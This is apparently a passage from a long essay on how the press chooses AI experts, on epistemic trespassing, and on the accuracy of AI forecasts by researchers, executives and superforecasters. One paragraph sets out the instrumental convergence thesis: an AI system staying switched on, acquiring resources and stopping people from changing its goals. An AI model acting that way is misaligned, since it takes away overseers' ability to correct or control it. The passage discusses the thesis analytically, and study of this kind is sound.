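The word "experts" does not specify where they worked. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The remaining third worked in government, universities, charities and elsewhere. The sample came from one newspaper over three months, and Barakat works for a firm that campaigns on technology and the public interest,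 but the result is in line with the older British one.

CARMA's counts are much larger and more recent. For 2025, the firm evaluated 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. Chief executives made up 43% of the main commentators (CARMA, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*), academics 26% and regulators 20% (Marketing-Interactive). For the first half of 2026, Sanchis analysed 6,006 articles and put chief executives at 30%, other senior executives at 25%, regulators at 22%, academics at 14%, creators and campaigning groups at 3% each, and trade unions at 1%.

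The categories for 2025 and 2026 don't seem to match, so the figures don't reliably show a fall in the influence of chief executives or a collapse in that of academics. The three groups reported for 2025 add up to 89%, which leaves little room for the "other senior executives" who supplied a quarter of the voices in 2026. CARMA may have counted some of them differently. It also describes chief executives as almost half of all commentators in its 2026 summary, although the chart shows 30%. The safest reading is that executives of all kinds supplied a little over half of the commentary in 2026, and academics about one-seventh.

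In Sanchis's ranking of individuals for early 2026, Musk has 30% of the "leading voices", Sam Altman of OpenAI 28% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 17%. All ten people on the list are chief executives and their shares add up to 100%, so the figures only compare these ten with one another, and Musk's 30% can't be compared with the 12% of articles from 2018. Musk and Altman, who have no research career, together have 58%, while the three who did AI research before they ran companies (Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral) have about a fifth.

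These counts support the complaint that the public hears a great deal from people who have never done AI research. But most of those people are executives talking about their business, and very few are physicists or actors.

The evidence is mixed on whether this makes the coverage too friendly. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reviewed research from several countries and concluded that coverage was mostly positive and often took the industry's claims at face value. But *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) describes the coverage in three leading American dailies as cautious and concerned with everyday uses. It also found that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American coverage is unusually cautionary by world standards, though much of the difference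 reflects a gloomier press in general.

### When the statement is the story

Sometimes a reporter calls no sources because an executive's remark is the reason for the story. The American journalist Karl Bode names this practice in *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, whose examples include a *Fortune* headline in which Musk predicts robot surgeons in three years, immortality, and no need for retirement savings. In another headline, from TechRadar, Altman predicts "Artificial Superintelligence (AGI)" within the year, which treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing, though most researchers distinguish them.

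In Bode's sarcastic version of the genre's rules, the writer must never challenge the claim, mention the executive's earlier predictions, ring an independent expert, or go back later to see whether the thing happened. Roush (2026) passed the post on to business reporters that March in *The problem with "CEO says" journalism*. The post is a polemic with hand-picked examples, so it can't show how common such articles are, but readers can use its rules to test any single article. The last rule matters most for predictions, because forecasters have less reason to be careful if nobody checks what they said.

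When Musk posted a few thoughts about an Apple marketing event, dozens of journalists wrote up the post within 18 hours in the hope of traffic from search engines, according to 404 Media's *Elon Musk Tweeted a Thing*. The post had taken Musk about three seconds. An article like this costs very little to produce, needs no knowledge of the subject, and features a name that people already search for, advantages that a computer scientist with a better-informed view doesn't offer.

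### Podcasts and social media

Executives increasingly avoid reporters altogether. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg, quoted by Talking Biz News, says the technology industry has looked for ways to "go direct", ideally through a host who knows the industry and isn't a journalist. Huet cites Lex Fridman and Dwarkesh Patel, who record very long interviews. Sanchis likewise describes podcasts as an important place for chief executives to promote positive views of AI.

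In some ways a long podcast is better than a newspaper quotation, because a guest has hours to explain an argument. This helps a researcher with a complicated view more than an executive with a slogan. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) chose Fridman's show to study disagreement about AI risk in *Why They Disagree* because its guests included safety researchers as well as technology entrepreneurs, and because Fridman put similar questions to many of them. But a podcast usually has no second source, so if a guest says something false and the host doesn't notice, nobody else is there to object.

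A company can also buy a show, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it acquired TBPN, a daily technology talk show known for friendly interviews with executives and for banging a gong to celebrate funding rounds. Michigan Public (2026) put its audience at about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube. That is small for a broadcaster, but the audience includes founders, investors and executives. Altman had called it his favourite technology show and had invested in the first company of one of its hosts.

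People can post on social media without persuading an editor, but their audiences differ greatly in size. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) compares ten accounts classed as "capital" with ten classed as "labour" in the debate over AI and layoffs. The capital accounts had about 21 million followers in total and the labour accounts about 3 million. Sam Altman alone had more followers than all ten labour accounts combined. The authors picked the accounts by hand, so the sevenfold gap describes only these twenty accounts, and the totals must count some followers more than once. The classification is also rough, since capital includes the working researchers Yann LeCun and Andrej Karpathy, as well as Ethan Mollick, a professor of management whom the paper calls an "AI researcher".

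Social media also feed the press, as Jacob Coxon's quick passage from a resignation post to CNN showed.

### False balance

Editors who worry about one-sided coverage usually try to add a voice from the other side. This can create false balance, giving two positions equal weight when the evidence, or nearly everyone who knows it, favours one of them. A familiar example is a television debate between one climate scientist and one person who denies that the climate is changing.

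AI is a harder case because eminent researchers disagree about how dangerous it is. An editor who invited LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who hold opposite extreme views, would represent both of them fairly. But viewers wouldn't know how many researchers hold views close to either one, and might suppose that the profession consists of two camps. Reporters who want a lively discussion have an incentive to choose people with extreme views. Including a sentence on what surveys of researchers have found would do more to correct the impression of two camps than adding a third guest.

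An article can also look balanced when it isn't. Barakat found that the *New York Times* tended to present people from companies as experts on what a technology could do, and people from universities and charities as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had said. One article described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", while company employees elsewhere were simply "AI experts". In such articles the academic gets a paragraph to object to the company's claim, but no chance to say that some other question matters more.

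Sometimes neither side of a debate about AI works in the field. On 4 June 2026 the *Financial Times* published an article by Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, who proposed "non-human corporations" run by AI agents under light regulation. Four days later the historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of several bestsellers, replied in the same paper that such companies could escape the penalties that restrain human owners. Sanchis presents the exchange as a sign of a growing divide over how to govern AI. No AI researcher took part, but it isn't obvious that one should have, because the dispute was mostly about corporate liability and a company lawyer would have been the more relevant expert.

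### Godfathers

Reporters have only a few words to tell readers why they should listen to someone, and a good label saves a paragraph of explanation. The best-known label in AI is "godfather", applied to Geoffrey Hinton. By March 2016 his own university's press office was using it in a headline. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2016) called him "The Godfather of Deep Learning", the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers. Hinton told the *Daily Telegraph*, in a profile the university also publicised, that he felt "slightly embarrassed by being called the godfather".

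The label has since expanded from one method to the whole field, although the field got its name when Hinton was eight. When he won the Nobel Prize in 2024, the headline was *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*.

Mayalo (2024) recalls that few people outside AI had heard of Hinton before the spring of 2023. That March, a CBS reporter asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, and Hinton replied, "It's not inconceivable." A few weeks later Hinton left Google and was soon giving interviews all over the world. For an editor who did not know the name, "godfather of AI" was enough to justify the airtime. The label fairly describes Hinton's standing among researchers, but it gives Hinton's remarks about unemployment or war the same authority as those about how neural networks learn, which Hinton has studied for half a century.

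The Nobel Prize gave reporters an even better label for Hinton, though an odder one because it was for physics. He said at the time that he was not a physicist and had dropped the subject after his first year at university because he couldn't do the maths.

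## Kinds of expertise and what each one covers

People who complain about famous outsiders assume that anyone without a research career in AI lacks the knowledge to judge its future. This is plainly true for some questions, such as how a neural network learns, but much less clear for others. Sociologists and philosophers have long thought about this kind of problem, mostly using examples from outside AI, such as sheep, vitamins and free will.

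### Doing a science and discussing it

The sociologists Collins and Evans drew on their own experience of studying scientists. A sociologist who begins studying a group of physicists knows too little to follow them. After enough time with them, the sociologist can discuss their work in an interesting way but still can't do it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) named this ability to discuss the work *interactional expertise*. Someone with *contributory expertise* can add to the science itself.

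Neither kind requires a qualification. Fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, and government scientists had to work out what to do about the sheep. The local farmers had no scientific training, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, and had farmed near a nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans count them as contributory experts, and think the scientists should have learned from them. AIDS activists in San Francisco had more success with medical researchers, but only after learning the language of the science.

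Collins and Evans give scientists who comment on other people's specialities, whom Galanos calls "expanding experts", only the same standing as any other citizen. They also observe that outsiders tend to be more certain than specialists about a scientific dispute, because outsiders hear a simplified version of it.

Collins and Evans allow that some experience carries over from one field to another, and they call this *referred expertise*. The managers of a large gravitational-wave project could not do all the science they supervised, but they had done comparable work elsewhere and knew what it involved. A physicist could claim a little referred expertise about AI, and might well be good at spotting a badly designed experiment, but could not use it to predict what the next language model will be able to do.

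### Four questions about the future

Sorting questions about AI's future into four groups makes it easier to see whose training helps with each. The groups are how present systems work, what later ones will be able to do, how they will affect society, and what people should do about it.

Training in machine learning is most useful for understanding how present systems work. AI researchers have this training, but it varies more than outsiders may suppose. Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Of these, 41% knew at most the name of Markov random fields, a textbook method for representing how variables depend on one another. Plenty of people do good work in AI without them, but the result means that two "AI experts" may know quite different things.

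Research experience also helps in predicting what later systems will be able to do. Researchers know which obstacles have recently been overcome, and those at frontier AI companies have access to models that outsiders don't. But forecasting also requires estimating how much investors will spend on chips and power stations and judging how far a trend can safely be extended, and a doctorate in machine learning may not teach either skill.

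AI's effects on society are mostly a matter for economists, lawyers, historians, psychologists and military specialists, and AI researchers have no special training to judge them. Collins and Evans use the term *reflexive historical science* for subjects like global warming. Nobody can rerun the history of the climate in a laboratory, and people change the outcome by reacting to it. AI is similar, because a forecast of mass unemployment might lead to a law that prevents it. Collins and Evans argue that in such cases experts on politics and policy belong in the technical discussion from the start. So computer scientists should not settle the facts first and then hand them over to everyone else.

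Deciding what to do takes some answer to the other three questions, some knowledge of how laws and treaties work in practice, and a judgment about values. AI researchers have only part of the knowledge and no special authority over the values. Collins and Evans separate knowledge from the right to a say with a thought experiment in which London financiers buy the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have acquired most of the right to a say in what happened to the sheep, but the farmers would still have understood the sheep better. Similarly, the public has a stake in AI, whatever it knows about the technology.

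To estimate existential risk from AI, someone has to judge how capable AI systems will become, what goals they will pursue, and whether people will notice a problem and manage to stop it. No profession trains its members in all of this.

### Epistemic trespassing

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this and found that the doses did not have the effects he had claimed. *Epistemic Trespassing*, by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018), opens with Pauling's case. Ballantyne counts people as experts in a field only if they have enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Trespassers are experts in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack the evidence or the skill. Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions about subjects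 outside their own, but not to their looking into them.

Pauling's case is easy because the question was medical. Ballantyne is more interested in what he calls *hybridized questions*, which take evidence or skills from several fields to answer. Finding out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in just one of these fields who gives a confident answer is trespassing on the others, perhaps without noticing. Most questions about the future of AI are hybridized, so a computer scientist who confidently predicts mass unemployment is trespassing as much as an actor would be. This seriously weakens the complaint about outsiders, because researchers put in charge of the whole debate would be trespassing too.

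Ballantyne considers three excuses a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. Another is that the trespasser's own evidence already settles the matter, which is hard to believe if informed people are still arguing. He takes the third most seriously, which is that skills transfer between fields. Sometimes skills do transfer. In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. But skills often fail to transfer even between tasks that look alike. Brazilian children who could do the arithmetic for selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People who lack a skill are also often bad at noticing that they lack it, so a trespasser's confidence is weak evidence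 of skill.

Critics have found problems with this account. *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the excuse that another field is worthless, which Ballantyne himself uses against astrology, because the excuse convinces only people who already think so. The same problem arises in AI, where some machine learning researchers regard the theory of AI risk as empty speculation, and the theorists think those researchers haven't understood it. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. In AI the answer isn't obvious, as the specialists Galanos interviewed could not agree on what AI was. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers suppose, but that they must also know whom to defer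 to, and how.

Ballantyne suggests three fairly practical remedies. A trespasser can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did with the neuroscience of free will. Experts can also keep to conditional claims, such as "if the other field shows this, then that follows". Or they can work with someone from the other field who will tell them when they are wrong, an arrangement Ballantyne compares to a legal right of way across a neighbour's land.

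### Five hard cases

Hawking seems the clearest trespasser, since he had no training in AI or economics. But he wrote his 2014 article with Stuart Russell, the kind of partner Ballantyne recommends. The article's call to prepare for superintelligence was also modest, and people don't need to know how to build an AI system to see why it is reasonable. Hawking's later remarks about AI being the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity are harder to defend on these grounds, unless he checked them with someone like Russell.

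One of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known ideas about AI is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that almost any final goal gives an AI system reasons to pursue certain intermediate ones. The system will do better at nearly anything if it stays switched on, acquires resources and stops people from changing its goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces the thesis largely to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The thesis is a philosophical argument, and a philosopher is well placed to judge what follows if a system pursues a goal consistently. The people who train and test companies' AI systems know more about whether those systems will do so.

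Most AI researchers are not experts on that argument either. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and among academics it was 70%. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.) The people least worried about catastrophe knew the least about these concepts. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments helps explain the lack of concern. But the lack of concern could also explain the unfamiliarity, because people who think a worry is silly don't usually read about it. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and the safety researchers numbered about ten, mostly from a single fellowship programme. Even so, the survey is direct evidence that a career in AI research doesn't automatically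 teach people the arguments about existential risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree, but he helped to found the study of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Collins and Evans would not count the missing degree against him, because they think long experience of the work puts someone at the centre of a speciality, and he has been thinking and writing about alignment since the early 2000s. Field tested respondents on one of his ideas, "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. A sceptic could reply that astrology has experts too. Collins and Evans admit that they have little to say about which fields deserve to count, except that a field's expertise should be continuous with that of accepted specialists. Alignment does fairly well on this test now that frontier AI companies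 employ researchers to work on it, though much of their work is experiments on trained models, and much of Yudkowsky's is theory that predates those models. He is therefore worth hearing on how things could go wrong, but his near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone needs more support, because that outcome also depends on how companies build future systems and what governments do.

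Hinton, unlike Hawking, is an expert on AI, but his expertise doesn't extend to jobs. He is an excellent source on what neural networks can learn to do, but whether a hospital then employs fewer doctors depends on costs, legal liability, the demand for scans and all the parts of the job that don't involve looking at images. When he advised in 2016 that we stop training radiologists, he predicted the future of the profession from the ability of the machine alone, without considering the other factors a labour economist would have asked about.

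An economist who predicts when AI will match people has the opposite problem. But economists can do useful work without knowing the date. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American economic growth of only 2.5% a year. The researchers also asked what would happen *if* AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the economists' and AI experts' answers for 2050: growth of 3.5% a year, about 10 million fewer jobs, and 80% of wealth held by the richest tenth. The question has the form of Ballantyne's conditional claim, so economists can say what rapid progress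 would do to the economy without guessing whether it will happen. Economists who do guess have some relevant knowledge, since investment helps drive progress, but they know much less than researchers about whether the technical obstacles will be overcome.

### Unlikely disasters

Even people with the right technical training can go wrong about risk. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The philosopher Huw Price thought this was an elementary mistake. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Anyone who dismisses the risk of human extinction therefore needs very strong evidence that it won't happen. Price says that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to provide it.

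A researcher who is 99.9% sure that AI will not kill everyone may be right about the probability and still wrong to dismiss the danger. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is, on average, eight million deaths, and no one would call a technology with that risk safe. Price adds that dismissive experts should also allow for the chance that they are mistaken, which may matter more than the estimate itself for a disaster this large.

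Price's historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials were scornful, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while NASA's engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100.

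The principle is sound, but it settles less than Price suggests. People can use it to decide when to investigate a danger, but not to judge how likely the danger is or whether a given precaution is worth taking. If the threshold for investigating is low enough, many invented catastrophes will also meet it. Price proposes the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in ten million, as a crude upper limit for the acceptable risk from AI, but it isn't clear what would correspond to a single flight, since the world develops a technology only once. Price is also a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is defending his own field.

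The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part that failed, which suggests a good reply to Price. The people who build the machines are in the best position to say which disasters are possible, and without their judgment outsiders will worry about things that could never happen. An engineer could have debunked, in a sentence or two, the story of the robot that shot 29 scientists and uploaded itself to a satellite. Technical knowledge can also reveal dangers that outsiders would miss. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system for designing medicines generated thousands of potential chemical weapons after a simple change of purpose.

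This reply is strongest for specific claims about present systems and gets weaker the further into the future a claim reaches, because a limit that an engineer knows from working with today's models may not apply to their successors. Specialists also disagree about what the limits are. In Field's survey, 27% thought existing methods could produce AI that outdoes the best human scientists, and the safety researchers were considerably more likely to think so than the academics.

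Technical experts also don't always give technical reasons. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that the destruction of humanity by AI was "very unlikely and speculative". She said this was because she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She may be right, but building present-day AI systems provides only limited evidence about how intelligence relates to values. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, also found that critics of existential risk mostly make their case in the media rather than in scholarly papers, so it can be hard to find the technical premise and check it. A researcher's claim that a scenario is impossible deserves much more weight if the researcher names the fact that rules it out.

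### Choosing between experts

Few newspaper readers can check whether Hinton or Yann LeCun is right about AI by studying the mathematics, so most can only look for signs of who is more likely to be right. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

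A layperson can't test most of the premises in an expert's argument, but can notice when one side keeps answering objections and the other ignores them. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the side that answers knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since a good debater can have both. This is a problem for people who learn about AI from television, because producers look for guests who speak well.

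Counting experts is less useful than it seems, because some may simply believe what others do. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert would accept it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. The expert's agreement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so the listener should now be 80% confident. If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view independently, the odds multiply by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second expert simply believes whatever the first one does, their agreement was certain whether or not the claim is true, and the listener should stay at 80%.

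A hundred readers who agree with Yudkowsky add little evidence beyond his own opinion unless they examined his argument in a way that could have led them to reject it. The same applies to a hundred employees who repeat their chief executive's forecast. Long lists of names on open letters are therefore weaker evidence than they look. They are still worth something, because scientists criticise one another and Goldman thinks it is often reasonable to assume that scientists are partly independent.

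A Turing Award for work on neural networks is excellent evidence of expertise in neural networks, but not necessarily in other subjects. A layperson can more easily check an expert's interests, such as who funds their work. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A whole field can also share a bias, for instance if everyone in it exaggerates to attract funding, as some of Galanos's interviewees admitted doing, and asking more people from that field won't correct it.

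*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and argues that such indirect checks don't reliably give laypeople a better justified view. This seems right about many close disputes but less convincing about track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all. Only an astronomer can work out now whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. If someone's predictions of this sort repeatedly come true, a layperson has good reason to believe that the person knows something, even without understanding how. Many forecasts about AI have now reached their dates, so anyone can check them. A forecast of extinction is different, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. People who make or reject such forecasts have to earn trust with predictions about smaller and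 earlier events.

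## Whether researchers predict AI better than outsiders

People have made predictions about AI with specific dates since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to compare how accurate the forecasters were. Researchers made some of the worst predictions. They mostly overestimated progress early on, and have mostly underestimated it in recent years.

### Misses in both directions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important. An automated prover settled a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra in 1996, but AI systems did not prove really famous ones until 2026. In 1965 Simon predicted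 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him giving a much shorter forecast of three to eight years, but Minsky said he had been misquoted. Grba attributes the field's habit of bold prediction partly to the vagueness of its basic theory.

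Geoffrey Hinton made a more specific mistake in 2016, when he told an audience in Toronto that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only reading scans, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

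In recent years, researchers have more often been too cautious. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest from 2021 to 2023 to predict scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, professional forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% within a year, but it reached 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such exercises, reports that AI experts also guessed too low, though by less. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while the professional forecasters kept underestimating. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that language models had surprised nearly everyone in 2022 and 2023, including the people who worked on them.

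Researchers have done better when asked about many things at once. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events some six years later and judged the researchers "just right" overall. Some milestones came earlier than predicted and others later, so the errors largely cancelled out. The good overall result is therefore little help to someone who wants to know about a single milestone, such as essay writing.

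The largest miss was in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) quotes a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median answer was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. In November 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median forecast, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of computer code, which independent mathematicians verified with several proof-checking programs.

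Rodney Brooks, who complained about famous people worrying over AI, is one of the few researchers who publicly check their own predictions. In January 2018 he published a list of predictions, with dates, about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every January since. His slow timetable for driverless cars proved much more accurate than the promises of the companies making them.

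### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil is the popular writer with the longest record of dated forecasts. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. This happened in 1997, so his forecast was far more accurate than Simon's. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contained long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, which anyone can check. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed his own 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them, or 86%, to be entirely or essentially correct.

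Other people graded the same year's predictions more strictly. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found only a little over half true or mostly true. Kurzweil had wrongly expected, for example, that most text would be dictated to computers by then. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of the predictions plainly false.

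Getting half his predictions right after ten years is still a respectable record for Kurzweil, since they were specific claims about technology and many sounded odd in 1999. But his record is hard to compare with anyone else's, because he gave no probabilities and some predictions were much easier than others. His best-known forecast, that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, is still open and looks less eccentric now than it did for many years.

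### The ninety-five predictions

In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a comparison of predictions by experts and non-experts that became the standard one. They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and collected by a Californian non-profit. Ninety-five of these gave a timetable for human-level AI. They reduced each timetable to one year, their estimate of when the speaker thought the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%. They usually took the midpoint if the speaker gave a range.

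Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predictions they studied put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. That is soon enough to interest people, but too far off for the speaker to have to answer for it soon. They also reported that experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and that both resembled predictions that had already failed. Many people have since cited this as evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge of AI's future.

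But the comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread column. In 2016 Grace, who runs a research group called AI Impacts, noticed that the published data did not identify who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used showed how each person arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one option. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it. AI Impacts sorted the speakers by occupation and found that the groups did differ. Futurists and researchers who worked specifically on general AI expected it soonest, other AI researchers later, and everyone else later still.

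The clustering at 15 to 25 years stands because it does not depend on the faulty column. The corrected comparison shows which group was more optimistic, not which was more accurate. It also suggests that people choose their work partly according to what they expect, since someone who thinks general AI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career trying to build it.

### Fame and accuracy

Most evidence on fame and forecasting comes from politics. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going, which made him wonder what "expert" meant. Over about two decades he collected some 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were little better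 than chance and worse than simple rules such as assuming that the recent trend would continue.

Tetlock also found that the experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues and, on the whole, less accurate. He argued that journalists favor people who see everything through one big idea because they sound clear and confident, even though people who draw on many ideas and qualify their claims make better forecasts.

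The same thing could easily happen with AI, because producers choose guests in the same way. But nobody seems to have scored a large sample of AI commentators by how famous they are, and the existing evidence is mixed. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. It had settled five of them by September 2026 and counted four as misses: Hinton on radiologists, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code. This is weak evidence, because there are only five forecasts and they were picked for being loud.

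Todd reached nearly the opposite conclusion by comparing several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18. AI experts expected too little progress, and the public and skilled general forecasters expected even less. The two sources conflict less than they seem to, because a forecast that comes true a year late counts as a miss but may still be closer than one that expected the event twenty years too late.

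Executives also have advantages that Tetlock's pundits lacked, since they see unreleased models and decide what their companies build next. And anyone who is always optimistic will do well when progress speeds up, even without insight. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the advances in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called it "pure fantasy".

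### Scoring a forecast

Comparing forecasters properly requires asking them for probabilities on the same questions and scoring the answers by a fixed rule. The usual rule is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens, the first scores 0.8 squared, or 0.64, and the second scores 0.4 squared, or 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.04 and 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

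Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it also means forecasters do best, on average, by giving their real opinion. The statistician David Aldous shows that if the true probability of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is due to chance and is the same for everyone, and the second is due to the forecaster's own error.

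Luck matters a lot when there are only a few questions. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and a good forecaster says 30% while a poor one says 10%. Under squared-error scoring, the good forecaster's expected penalty is 0.21 and the poor one's is 0.25. But 70% of the time the event won't happen, and the poor forecaster will get the lower penalty, 0.01 compared with 0.09. The better forecaster reliably comes out ahead only over many questions, so one famous success or failure is little evidence of anyone's skill.

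### The tournament of 2022

Tetlock's later contests identified a small group of people, called superforecasters, who were unusually good at predicting world events over a year or two. Few of them are AI researchers, so they are useful outsiders to compare with specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit where Tetlock is chief scientist, compared the two groups in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute put 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological risks into teams, and paid them for good forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others.

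Specialists and superforecasters remained far apart after months of argument with money at stake. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. They differed most over AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives the chance of extinction caused by AI as 3% for the specialists and 0.4% for the superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, and some later blamed the format, in which they waited days for strangers to answer their written comments.

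Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that specialists answering questions in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Neither group beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster.

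On the AI questions, the specialists forecast better than the superforecasters, but both groups greatly underestimated AI's progress. The questions covered three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%, which give Brier penalties of 0.84 and 0.95, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

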